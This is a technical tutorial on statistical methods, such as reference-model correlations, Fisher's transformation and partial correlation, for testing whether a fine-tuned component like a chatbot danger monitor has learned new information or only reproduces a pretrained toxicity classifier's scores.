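# Testing whether a trained model has learned new behaviour or only reproduces a pretrained classifier's outputs

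## What it means for a fine-tuned component to copy a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as toxic and harmless comments. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a related task and training it further on examples of the new one. A fine-tuned network that does well on its new task may have learned that task, or it may still be giving roughly its old answers, which are right often enough to score well. This question arises for image classifiers, safety monitors and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training and can carry over biases from the model they started from.

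Let C be the component under test, a network or part of one that a developer has trained for a new task, and let P be the pretrained classifier whose outputs C may be reproducing. The target Y is the set of labels or human ratings that C is meant to predict. Some tests also need a reference model R for comparison, such as one that learned the new task without starting from P. Each model gives every input a numerical score, which a threshold may then turn into a class. C copies P when C's score carries no information about Y beyond what P's score provides. C can still differ from P under this definition, as long as the differences are unrelated to Y.

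### The parts of a network that fine-tuning changes

The early and middle layers of a neural network turn an input $x$ into a long list of numbers, called its activations or representation, $h(x)$. The last layer, the head, turns that list into a score. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum, $w \cdot h(x)$. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as the presence of an insult. The head's weights determine how much each feature affects the score.

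*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) describes the usual ways to fine-tune a model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Head-only fine-tuning trains only the final layer. With adapters, the developer inserts small new layers into the frozen network and trains those. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a correction to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, so that $W = W_0 + \alpha BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If $W_0$ is 1,024 by 1,024 and the inner dimension of $BA$ is 16, the developer trains about 33,000 numbers and keeps roughly a million frozen.

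A probe resembles a head, but researchers train it to find out what a network's intermediate representations contain. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a classifier that maps those representations to some property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard caution that a successful probe shows the property can be read from the activations, but not whether the network relies on it. C can be a head, an adapter, a probe or the whole network.

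What C can have learned depends on whether only its head was trained or the whole network was fine-tuned. As *AdapterTune* (2026) notes, head-only training cannot change the representation, so a new head can only weigh P's existing features differently. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves this for an idealised case with two layers, Gaussian inputs and orthogonal features. A network pretrained with $m$ features can learn one that was absent from its pretraining and keep the old ones, provided its output weights adapt much faster than its hidden weights. The number of examples it needs grows with the dimension of the input but does not depend on $m$. Fine-tuning therefore does not by itself restrict C to copying P.

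### Why accuracy on the new task does not settle it

Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, illustrate the difficulty with an example. Alice trains a network to tell cats from dogs. Bob refits only its last layer to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, and gets remarkable results. If the cats in the pictures are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors, the features Alice's network learned for telling cats from dogs already separate most indoor scenes from outdoor ones. In experiments where Mohamud and Brink controlled the correlation between the two tasks, accuracy on the second task rose steadily with the correlation.

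Suppose a developer fine-tunes a toxicity classifier P into a monitor C, which scores how far a message to a chatbot asks for dangerous help. Perspective API, which websites use to score comments, is probably the best-known toxicity classifier. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Perspective API defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion, according to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022). The same paper describes reusing classifiers far outside their original setting as common practice, because good datasets are hard to build. Some retraining does seem necessary, since Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *ToxicChat* that models trained on existing toxicity datasets performed poorly on real user messages to a chatbot.

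Toxicity and danger overlap, but a polite question about how to poison a reservoir is dangerous without being toxic, and an insult to the chatbot is toxic without being dangerous. Suppose the old label (toxic or not) and the new one (dangerous or not) agree on 850 of 1,000 messages. A perfect toxicity classifier with its output renamed "danger" is then 85% accurate on the new task without any further training. If C is also 85% accurate, it may be that renamed classifier, or it may be right on all 150 messages where the labels disagree and wrong on 150 others. Only C's results on those 150 messages can distinguish the two cases. A conflict set is a test set deliberately built from messages on which the two labels disagree.

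Testing on new data from the same source as the training data does little to show whether a component has copied a classifier. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts safe or unsafe. On test prompts from the training source, these models beat an 8-billion-parameter model that worked from a written instruction alone. But they wrongly flagged 27 to 66% of harmless prompts that merely look harmful, compared with 2 to 3% for the larger model. They had not started from a toxicity classifier, so this is not copying, but accuracy on the ordinary test set missed the problem in the same way it can miss copying, presumably because the set held too few prompts that look harmful but aren't, or the reverse.

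### Four claims that come apart

"C just copies P" can mean at least four things:

- C gives the same output as P on every input: $C(x) = P(x)$.
- C's output is some function of P's output: $C(x) = g(P(x))$.
- C predicts Y no better than P does.
- C's computation runs through the features that P computes.

In the strictest sense, C copies P only if the two give identical outputs on every input. Researchers who study model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers, call this functional equivalence. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes it from fidelity, which is agreement on inputs from a particular distribution. A finite test can only measure fidelity, and even high fidelity is hard to achieve. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues studied distillation, where a developer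 trains a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher". With enough examples, a small digit classifier matched its teacher on over 99% of test images. A larger network for sorting photographs into 100 categories fell far short of that, although it had the same architecture as its teacher. If training only to imitate misses by this much, training on a different task will almost never reproduce P exactly, so the lack of an exact match is poor evidence that C has learned something.

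A component can copy a classifier by rescaling or inverting its scores. Suppose P scores three messages 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and C scores them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The two disagree on every message, but $C = 1 - P$, so you can calculate C's scores from P's without running C. Mohamud and Brink's simplest model always produces rescaled or inverted copies. In it, Alice's network reduces the input to one number $f(x)$ and predicts with probability $\sigma(f(x))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Bob keeps $f$ and refits a single weight $v$, so his prediction is $\sigma(v f(x))$. A positive $v$ sharpens or flattens Alice's prediction, and a negative $v$ inverts it. When the features behind the two tasks were negatively correlated, Alice's unchanged network did worse than guessing on Bob's task, while the refitted one could do well even though Bob's training had learned only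 a sign and a scale.

How well C predicts Y is separate from how closely it follows P. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled large language models into small ones and found no significant correlation, on mathematical reasoning, between a student's performance and its rate of agreement with the teacher. So C can predict Y as well as P does without being a copy of P. For example, if P and C each catch 60 of 100 dangerous messages, with equally few false alarms, but only 30 of the messages are caught by both, then C is no better than P, but a developer who runs both catches 90.

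Conversely, a better score does not prove that C contains new information. A function of P cannot contain more information about Y than P does, but it can put that information in a more usable form. For example, if danger sets in abruptly at some level of toxicity, a C that outputs only "above" or "below" that level can correlate with Y more strongly than P's raw score does and still be a pure copy. Copying therefore includes every function of P. It also includes a function of P with irrelevant noise added, although the result is no longer strictly a function of P.

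Outputs alone cannot settle the claim about features, because it concerns the inside of the network. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish functional similarity (of outputs) from representational similarity (of activations) and point out that similar outputs can come from different representations. Two accurate models must agree on most items even if they are unrelated. If their accuracies on the same labels are $a_1$ and $a_2$, they are both right, and so agree, on at least $a_1 + a_2 - 1$ of the items. Stanton and colleagues give the example of accuracies of 75% and 95%, which force agreement on at least 70% of the test items. At 99% each, the minimum is 98%, so for practical purposes an independently trained model of that quality passes the test of identical outputs even though it shares no weights with P. Real networks can agree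 more often than chance predicts. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that pairs of classifiers on ImageNet, a large photo benchmark, are right or wrong together about 25 percentage points more often than if their mistakes were independent. Klabunde and colleagues add that high agreement may only mean that the test inputs were easy.

C can also work entirely through P's features and be nothing like P. In a further experiment, Mohamud and Brink showed the network pictures of two digits side by side. Alice's labels were for the left digit and Bob's were for the right, with no correlation between the two. Bob still beat the 10% rate of guessing by refitting only the output layer. Alice's network still encoded some information about the right digit, which was useless for her task but which a new output layer could use.

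### The running example and its three correlations

Back to the toxicity classifier and the monitor. The developer has human ratings Y, of how far each message asks for dangerous help, for 1,000 held-out messages, meaning messages that played no part in training C or in choosing its settings. On these messages (the figures are fictional) the correlations are

$$r(C,P) = 0.80, \qquad r(P,Y) = 0.50, \qquad r(C,Y) = 0.60.$$

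Each $r$ is a Pearson correlation. For C and P, with scores $c_i$ and $p_i$ on message $i$ and averages $\bar c$ and $\bar p$, it is

$$r(C,P) = \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \bar c)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar c)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}.$$

A message adds to the numerator when both models score it above their own average, or both below, and subtracts when one scores it above and the other below. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. At 1 the points $(p_i, c_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 a straight line through P's scores does not help predict C's. A value of 0.80 means that for a message one standard deviation above average on P, the best-fitting line predicts a C score 0.8 standard deviations above average. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the line accounts for. P's scores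 account for 64% of the variance in C's scores and 25% of the variance in the human ratings, and C's scores account for 36% of the variance in the ratings. With 1,000 messages, the usual 95% intervals are about 0.78 to 0.82 for r(C,P), 0.45 to 0.55 for r(P,Y) and 0.56 to 0.64 for r(C,Y).

Pearson's formula subtracts averages and divides by spreads, so shifting or stretching a score leaves $r$ unchanged, and inverting it only flips the sign. A correlation of 1 or −1 between C and P would therefore reveal any straight-line copy, including an inverted one. If the relationship is curved, $r$ falls short of 1 or −1 even when the order of the items is preserved. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) therefore also reports Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks and is unaffected by curves that keep the items in order.

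The messages have to be new to C because a leak biases the test toward finding that C has learned something new. On a message from its training set, C may reproduce the human rating Y from memory, while P has no memory of Y. C then appears to carry information about danger that P lacks, even if it is otherwise a copy of P. Leaks are easy to miss. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows in the public safety dataset they used shared a prompt with the training rows, 34 of them with a different label, and they removed the overlap before scoring.

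The monitor's outputs are neither identical to P's nor a linear function of them, since r(C,P) is well short of 1. The monitor also predicts the human ratings better than P's raw score does. It could still be a copy whose outputs depend only on P. Suppose that P's scores follow a bell curve and that C outputs one value for the upper half of them and another for the lower half. C's correlation with P is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80. If the human ratings jump at the same midpoint and are otherwise unrelated to P, then r(C,Y) can be 0.60 while r(P,Y) is 0.48, which is close enough to 0.50 for sampling error to explain the difference.

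A monitor that has learned something can produce the same correlations. Suppose P's representation contains two uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1: $u$, for abusive wording, and $v$, for requests for instructions. P's own head uses only $u$, so $P = u$. Head-only fine-tuning gives $C = 0.8u + 0.6v$, which correlates with P at exactly 0.80. If $u$ correlates with the ratings at 0.50 and $v$ at one third, then r(C,Y) is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.60. This C uses only P's features, but it carries information about danger that P's score lacks. Partial correlation measures how strongly C and Y correlate after subtracting what P predicts of each. It is calculated from the same three correlations, so it is nearly the same for both monitors.

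## Correlating the component's outputs with reference models

The monitor C in the running example correlates with the toxicity classifier P at 0.80. On its own, that number is hard to interpret. Because toxicity and danger overlap, any competent danger monitor will correlate with P to some degree, whether or not it started from P. To find out to what degree, the developer can train some danger monitors without P and measure them:

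1. Choose inputs that none of the models saw in training, preferably from the traffic C will face in use.
2. Run C, P and the reference models R on the same inputs, and record each score before any threshold.
3. Compute r(C,P), and r(R,P) for each reference model.
4. Check whether r(C,P) would be unusual among the values of r(R,P).

Reference models are needed because an expected correlation worked out from the human ratings Y alone is usually too low. If R correlates with the ratings at 0.60, as C does, and shares nothing with P beyond what both share with the ratings, then r(R,P) is 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.30. Models usually share much more than that, because they respond to the same words and most of them learned language from much the same web text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate how well a résumé fitted a job description,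 for 1,800 pairs. The ratings of two models from different companies, both of average accuracy, correlated at about 0.64. A developer who expected 0.30 could easily mistake separately built models for copies.

### Choosing the reference models

A danger monitor trained from scratch on C's training examples controls for the overlap between the two tasks and for anything peculiar to those examples. But unlike C, it did not start from P and had no pretraining, so either difference could explain why it correlates with P less than C does. It will probably also be less accurate than C, which could lower the correlation too. In the résumé study, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy went with a rise of about 0.1 in its correlation with the other models, while being from the same company went with a rise of only 0.03.

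Fine-tuning a different pretrained model on the same examples, with the same settings, removes most of this ambiguity. C and R then differ mainly in their starting weights, which makes this the best choice if the developer can use only one kind of reference. The other model should be about as capable and as recent as the one behind P, because old or weak reference models would make r(C,P) look high even if C had kept nothing particular to P. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) correlated the mistakes of language models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading commercial models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, about the same as Google's Gemini models among themselves (0.40), but a leading model and a small open one correlated at only 0.07. Agreement also seems to be rising with each generation. In *Language Models Agree With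 Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared which sentences of a document different models select. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026.

The developer can also retrain P itself on toxicity, changing only the random seed. The correlation between P and this second version shows how closely two toxicity classifiers with the same training resemble each other. If it is 0.85, then C, at 0.80, is nearly as close to P as another toxicity classifier would be. If C correlates equally well with both versions, it resembles toxicity classifiers of this type in general. If it correlates better with P, it has probably kept some of the chance features of P's training run. Retraining with a new seed does not produce a duplicate. Hossain and colleagues found that the mistakes of two judges that differed only in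 their seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, against a mean of 0.24 for different models.

Another company's toxicity classifier has a similar purpose to the pretrained classifier P, but different training data and weights. If the component C correlates with it as strongly as with P, then C follows toxicity in general, and P's particular scores are not needed to explain C's. Even then, C's outputs may contain no information about danger beyond what toxicity provides.

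*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses unrelated models as controls to test whether a company derived its language model from someone else's. The test counts how often two models continue a short random prompt with the same token (a word or part of one). It reports a derivation if the suspect model agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the controls. On two benchmarks covering more than 600 public models, 90 to 95% of the derivations it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the real ones. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included specialist models for fields such as medicine and programming. If all the controls are general-purpose models, two unrelated medical models can agree with each other more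 than with any control, and the test then wrongly reports a derivation.

A control model that also descends from the parent raises the baseline and hides real derivations. Such relatives can be hard to spot. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement linking the two. When the parent is uncertain, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that tests and excludes candidates one by one, leaving a set that contains every true parent with a probability chosen in advance.

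### A worked test with five reference models

Suppose the developer fine-tunes five general language models, each from a different source, on C's training examples. On the 1,000 held-out messages, the outputs of these reference models correlate with P's at 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.74. C's correlation of 0.80 is higher than all five, but with so few reference models the difference could be due to chance.

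Correlations cannot exceed 1, so equal steps mean more near the top of the scale than in the middle. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to correct for this:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

It turns the five correlations into 0.829, 0.867, 0.887, 0.908 and 0.950, with a mean $\bar z$ of 0.888 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.045. C's 0.80 becomes 1.099. If C were simply a sixth model of the same kind, the following ratio would follow a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of reference models:

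$$t = \frac{z_C - \bar z}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}} = \frac{1.099-0.888}{0.0452 \times \sqrt{1.2}} \approx 4.2.$$

With 4 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.013, so a sixth monitor built without P would fall at least this far from the average, in either direction, about 13 times in 1,000. Converted back to correlations, the range that should contain 95% of such monitors is 0.64 to 0.77.

The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation between single models, because C is a single model. Leaving it out gives a t of 10.4, but that tests whether the average reference model correlates with P at 0.80, which is a different question. It would also be a mistake to consider only the sampling error from the 1,000 messages, because with enough messages, any two models differ significantly in how closely they resemble P. More messages therefore can't make up for too few reference models.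 Nikolić and colleagues found that about 95% of their reported derivations were correct with up to 1,000 prompts, but the share fell as they added more, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to derivation.

The p-value of 0.013 is based on only five reference models, and a sixth at 0.79 would raise it to 0.11. With only two, at 0.70 and 0.72, it would be 0.10, although both are far below 0.80. The calculation also assumes that the transformed correlations are normally distributed, and five values are too few to check this. Without that assumption, the developer knows only that C had the highest correlation of the six, which would happen by chance one time in six. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 reference models.

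The reference models also have to be independent of one another. Suppose all five started from the same language model, and differences in starting model account for half the variance among monitors from different starting points. The five would then be too similar, and the formula would understate the real spread. Correcting for this gives a t of 2.6 and a p-value of 0.06.

If the reference models were well chosen, the result supports the claim that C resembles P more than the task requires. The extra resemblance probably comes from C having started from P. The overlap between toxicity and danger does not explain it, because the reference models learned from the same examples.

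C may still have learned something else. In the running example, a pure copy of P and a monitor with new information both reached 0.80, so both would get a t of 4.2. Most fine-tuned components, including those that learned a lot, should be unusually close to the model they came from. Nikolić and colleagues found that the true parent was the most similar candidate for 93% of derived models in one benchmark and 89% in the other.

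A low correlation with P does not rule out copying either. Suppose C outputs 1 for the 5% of messages that P scores as most toxic and 0 for the rest. C is then a pure copy of P, but if P's scores follow a bell curve, r(C,P) is only 0.47, far below the value for every reference model. Running the test on components trained to copy P would show how often the test misses copying.

### How strongly other models correlate

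A correlation of 0.80 between models is high but not extraordinary. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ho compared nine language models on yes-or-no questions about topics such as personality, politics and attitudes to risk, using the first 200 questions from each of nine sets. The highest correlation was 0.76, between two sizes of the same model, flan-t5. The Qwen models correlated best with similarly sized members of their own family, and one of the GPT models correlated only weakly with all the others. So two models from the same family can come close to 0.80, at least on questions like these, even if neither was built from the other.

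Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, correlated models' errors instead of their raw outputs, which removes agreement that arises only because both models are right. When they trained different algorithms on the same housing data, all the correlations between errors in predicted prices were positive. Random forests, gradient-boosted trees and generalized additive models had strongly correlated errors (above 0.7, by the paper's definition). The errors of two neural networks correlated strongly with each other and with those of plain linear regression. On small photographs, two convolutional networks made similar errors, but these had little in common with the other methods' errors. Models trained on the same data for the same target can therefore still differ substantially by algorithm, so a reference model should have the same architecture as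 C where possible.

In another experiment, they trained eight copies of one algorithm on the housing data, leaving out a different input variable each time. The models' errors still correlated moderately to strongly, and most strongly among the models that kept the three most useful variables: longitude, latitude and median income. Similarly, if a few words are enough to identify most of the dangerous messages in a text dataset, every monitor will likely rely on those words, and the reference models will correlate highly with one another.

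Li and colleagues also fine-tuned eight language models on the same financial news and found more widespread correlations than among the image models they had trained from scratch. They attribute this to the language models' shared transformer architecture, but overlap in the models' pretraining text could explain it equally well.

In their final experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained image networks on each of four datasets, and correlated the error rates on one dataset with those on another. The rates rose and fell together. For example, the networks VGG16 and VGG19 made fewer errors than ResNet50 and ResNet101 on every dataset. So a good starting network helps on several tasks. This experiment is their closest to a test of copying, but it gives little evidence about whether two networks fine-tuned from the same starting network give similar scores to the same picture.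 Each correlation is also based on only eight points, and with so few points a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.94.

### What distorts the correlations

Anything that C, P and the reference models share raises all the correlations. If the same people rated toxicity and danger, every model will learn their rating habits, and messages that appear in both training sets will also influence every model. The comparison cancels these effects only if they raise r(C,P) and r(R,P) equally. If P's training messages overlap with C's but the developer trained the reference models on other data, r(C,P) will exceed r(R,P) for a reason unrelated to P's weights.

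Difficulty has the same effect, because models tend to fail on the same hard items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Adjusting for the difficulty of each question substantially reduced the excess correlations between models and made some slightly negative.

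But difficulty has to be estimated from the models themselves, and that can hide a real resemblance. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict people's incomes, 40 of them random forests. When they estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, the forests no longer seemed correlated, because any case that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The correlations reappeared when they added other kinds of model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty as measured by the small open models, however, the correlation between the leading models' mistakes barely changed on one dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The items that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for leading models, so this does not show how much of the correlation is due to difficulty. For the test of C, it is safer to draw the reference models from several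 families and to decide beforehand which kinds of resemblance should count as normal.

The scale of the scores can matter as much as the choice of models. A classifier's probability $p$ comes from a logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can take any value. Suppose P gives five messages the logits −6, −4, −2, 1 and 5, and C gives them −2, −4, −6, 1 and 5. C reverses P's order for the first three messages, but this difference almost disappears when the logits are converted to probabilities, because all three fall between 0.002 and 0.12. The correlation is 0.98 for probabilities, 0.79 for logits and 0.60 for ranks. When most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, Pearson's correlation mainly reflects whether the models put the same messages on the same side. Logits or ranks show more of the differences between the models, but they also give weight to differences among messages that both models score as plainly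 harmless. The developer has to use the same scale for C and every reference model.

The correlation also depends on how widely P's scores spread on the test messages. If the relationship between the models is linear with even scatter, halving that spread relative to normal traffic lowers a correlation of 0.80 to 0.55 and one of 0.71 to 0.45. Doubling it, for example by picking mostly extreme messages, raises them to 0.94 and 0.90. Ho found that with the words "Hitler mode:" in front of each question, the answers of all but one of the models tended to correlate more strongly with the others', probably because the prefix drew similarly extreme answers from them. Ho also found that a model's answers to similarly worded questions correlate highly, so 1,000 messages that include many paraphrases of each other amount to fewer than 1,000 independent observations.

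## What partial correlation measures

The comparison with reference models suggests that the monitor C is unusually close to the toxicity classifier P, but it doesn't show whether C has learned anything about danger. To find out, the developer needs the human ratings Y. When C scores a message as more dangerous than its toxicity suggests, the raters may agree, or C's departures from P may be unrelated to the ratings. Partial correlation measures how closely C's departures from P match the raters' departures from P.

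### From residuals to the formula

Rescale C, P and Y so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the held-out messages, which leaves their correlations unchanged. Let $c$, $p$ and $y$ be the rescaled values for one message. The best straight-line prediction of $c$ from $p$ is $r(C,P)\,p$, and the best prediction of $y$ is $r(P,Y)\,p$. The residuals are what these predictions miss:

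$$e_C = c - r(C,P)\,p, \qquad e_Y = y - r(P,Y)\,p.$$

Suppose a polite question about how to poison a reservoir has a toxicity score half a standard deviation below average, so $p = -0.5$. With the running example's correlations of 0.80 and 0.50, the lines predict −0.4 for C and −0.25 for the human rating. If C gives the message 0.8 and the raters give it 1.75, the residuals are 1.2 and 2.0. Both are positive, so this message raises the correlation between the residuals.

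The partial correlation $r(C,Y \mid P)$ is the ordinary correlation between $e_C$ and $e_Y$ over all the messages. Multiplying the two residuals and averaging gives their covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_C,e_Y) = r(C,Y) - 2\,r(C,P)\,r(P,Y) + r(C,P)\,r(P,Y) = r(C,Y) - r(C,P)\,r(P,Y).$$

P accounts for a share $r(C,P)^2$ of the variance in C, which leaves $e_C$ with a variance of $1 - r(C,P)^2$. In the same way, $e_Y$ has a variance of $1 - r(P,Y)^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the formula:

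$$r(C,Y \mid P) = \frac{r(C,Y) - r(C,P)\,r(P,Y)}{\sqrt{\left(1 - r(C,P)^2\right)\left(1 - r(P,Y)^2\right)}}.$$

The product $r(C,P)\,r(P,Y)$ is the correlation that C would have with the ratings if it tracked them only by tracking P. In the running example that is 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40, while C's actual correlation with the ratings is 0.60. So

$$r(C,Y \mid P) = \frac{0.60 - 0.40}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.385.$$

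Squared, this is 0.15, so C's residual accounts for about 15% of the variance in the ratings that P leaves unexplained.

Swapping C and P in the formula gives $r(P,Y \mid C)$, which measures whether P has any information about danger that C lacks. Its value is (0.50 − 0.48)/0.48, or about 0.04, so the monitor has kept nearly everything in P's score that helps predict the ratings.

Fisher's transformation, which the developer used to compare correlations between models, also gives a confidence interval for a partial correlation. With $n$ messages and $k$ controlled variables, the standard error of $z$ is about $1/\sqrt{n-k-3}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 1$, the standard error is 0.032. A partial correlation of 0.385 becomes a $z$ of 0.406, and converting the 95% interval around $z$ back to correlations gives 0.33 to 0.44. The interval for $r(P,Y \mid C)$ runs from −0.02 to 0.10, which includes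 zero.

About 50 messages would be enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.385 four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.10 as often takes nearly 800 messages. A small test set can therefore miss modest learning, so the developer should check the upper end of the interval before concluding that C has learned nothing.

### Two monitors with the same correlation with P

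In the running example, the monitor that learned something was $C = 0.8u + 0.6v$, where $u$ stood for abusive wording and $v$ for requests for instructions. P's score is $u$, so subtracting what P predicts of C leaves $0.6v$. The partial correlation of 0.385 therefore measures how well requests for instructions predict the part of the ratings that P's score does not predict.

Now suppose fine-tuning has only added noise, so that $C = 0.8u + 0.6n$, where $n$ is random and unrelated to danger. This noisy copy also correlates with P at 0.80. But it correlates with the ratings at only 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40, which makes the formula's numerator zero.

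| | Monitor that learned | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| $r(C,P)$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $r(C,Y)$ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| $r(C,Y \mid P)$ | 0.385 | 0 |
| $r(P,Y \mid C)$ | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| $r(C,P \mid Y)$ | 0.72 | 0.76 |

In a sample of 1,000 messages, the noisy copy's partial correlation would usually fall between −0.06 and 0.06, far from 0.385.

The noisy copy predicts the ratings less well than P does, but a monitor that isn't just a copy can also do worse than P. Suppose a third monitor correlates with P at 0.80 and with the ratings at 0.45, below P's 0.50. Its partial correlation is about 0.10, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.16. This monitor is a poor replacement for P, but a developer who used both would predict danger slightly better than with P alone.

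The partial correlation can also be negative. If fine-tuning had taught C to treat requests for instructions as harmless, so that $C = 0.8u - 0.6v$, the partial correlation would be −0.385. C's score would then carry information about danger that P's lacks, so C wouldn't be a copy, but it would have learned to score these requests in the wrong direction. A developer who wants to know whether C copies P should therefore test for both positive and negative partial correlations.

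*A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (Epskamp and Fried, 2016) explains that if the variables are jointly normal, a partial correlation of zero means that C and Y are conditionally independent given P. C's score then adds no information about Y beyond what P's score provides. Without joint normality, the formula still removes only the linear part of P's influence. The all-or-nothing copy described earlier, whose output jumps at P's midpoint, would therefore have a partial correlation of about 0.41, even though P alone determines its output.

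The residuals can come from curves as well as straight lines. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They saved each model at several points during training and measured its accuracy on a test set from the training source and on seven others. Accuracy on all eight tends to rise as the model improves. To remove this shared trend, they used flexible curves to predict accuracy on each outside test set from accuracy on the training source, then correlated the residuals.

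Some pairs of test sets had a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. Fitting straight lines gave much the same results as fitting curves. Each data point in this study is a saved version of a model, whereas in the test of C it is a message. Still, if doing better than expected on one test set is such a poor guide to results on another, the developer should calculate $r(C,Y \mid P)$ separately on messages from several sources.

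### What the other partial correlations measure

It would be easy to control for the wrong variable. A developer who wants to know how much C resembles P beyond what the task requires might control for the human ratings and calculate $r(C,P \mid Y)$. In the running example this is

$$r(C,P \mid Y) = \frac{0.80 - 0.60 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.72,$$

and for the noisy copy it is 0.76. Both values are high because both monitors respond to abusive wording even where it has no bearing on danger. This partial correlation shows that C and P share something besides the target. It barely separates the monitor that learned from the one that didn't.

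A high value also does not show that C inherited anything from P. For example, a reference model R that correlates with the ratings at 0.60 and with P at 0.71 (the median for the five reference models) has an $r(R,P \mid Y)$ of 0.59, even though it did not start from P.

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, sets out the possible tests for a trained model's predictions (C), its target (Y) and a confounder. A confounder is a variable, such as a patient's age or head motion, that can help a model predict the target even though researchers want the model to rely on something else. With P as the confounder, Spisak's "full confounder test" checks whether C and Y are independent given P, meaning that P could account for all of C's success. The "partial confounder test" checks whether C and P are independent given Y. A further test checks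 whether P and Y are independent given C, which corresponds to $r(P,Y \mid C)$.

Spisak recommends the partial confounder test for most purposes, because researchers who build a medical model usually don't want the confounder to influence its predictions at all. The developer of C has less reason to object if C's outputs resemble P's, as long as C adds something. The full confounder test is therefore the relevant test of whether C only copies P.

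Together, the two tests can show that a variable influenced a model's predictions without explaining all of the model's success. Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, applied both to a model that predicted intelligence test scores from brain scans. Its predictions accounted for 9.5% of the variance in the scores. The partial confounder test showed that age group and scan date had both influenced the predictions (p < 0.0001), but the full confounder test rejected the hypothesis that either variable explained all of the model's success (p < 0.0001). A model that predicted autism diagnoses showed the same pattern for head motion and scanning centre. Likewise, the monitor in the running example still resembles P in ways unrelated to danger, but has also learned something about danger.

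To ask whether C resembles P more than a reference model explains, the developer can control for R instead of Y. Suppose C correlates with R at 0.75. Then

$$r(C,P \mid R) = \frac{0.80 - 0.75 \times 0.71}{\sqrt{(1-0.75^2)(1-0.71^2)}} \approx 0.57.$$

Zero is the wrong baseline for this value, so it is weaker evidence of a special link between C and P than it looks. Suppose another monitor, built without P, also correlates with R at 0.75 and with P at 0.71. Its partial correlation with P, controlling for R, is 0.38. Controlling for R leaves some of the ordinary resemblance between danger monitors and P, because a single reference model only roughly represents what they have in common.

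Controlling for several reference models removes more of the correlation with P than controlling for one. Suppose there are five, and each correlates at 0.71 with P and at 0.75 with the other four, with C and with the other monitor. Controlling for all five lowers C's partial correlation to 0.41 and the other monitor's to 0.13. The gap between these two values is the evidence for a special link between C and P. A high partial correlation is still consistent with both learning and copying, since the noisy copy would get 0.68 with a single reference model.

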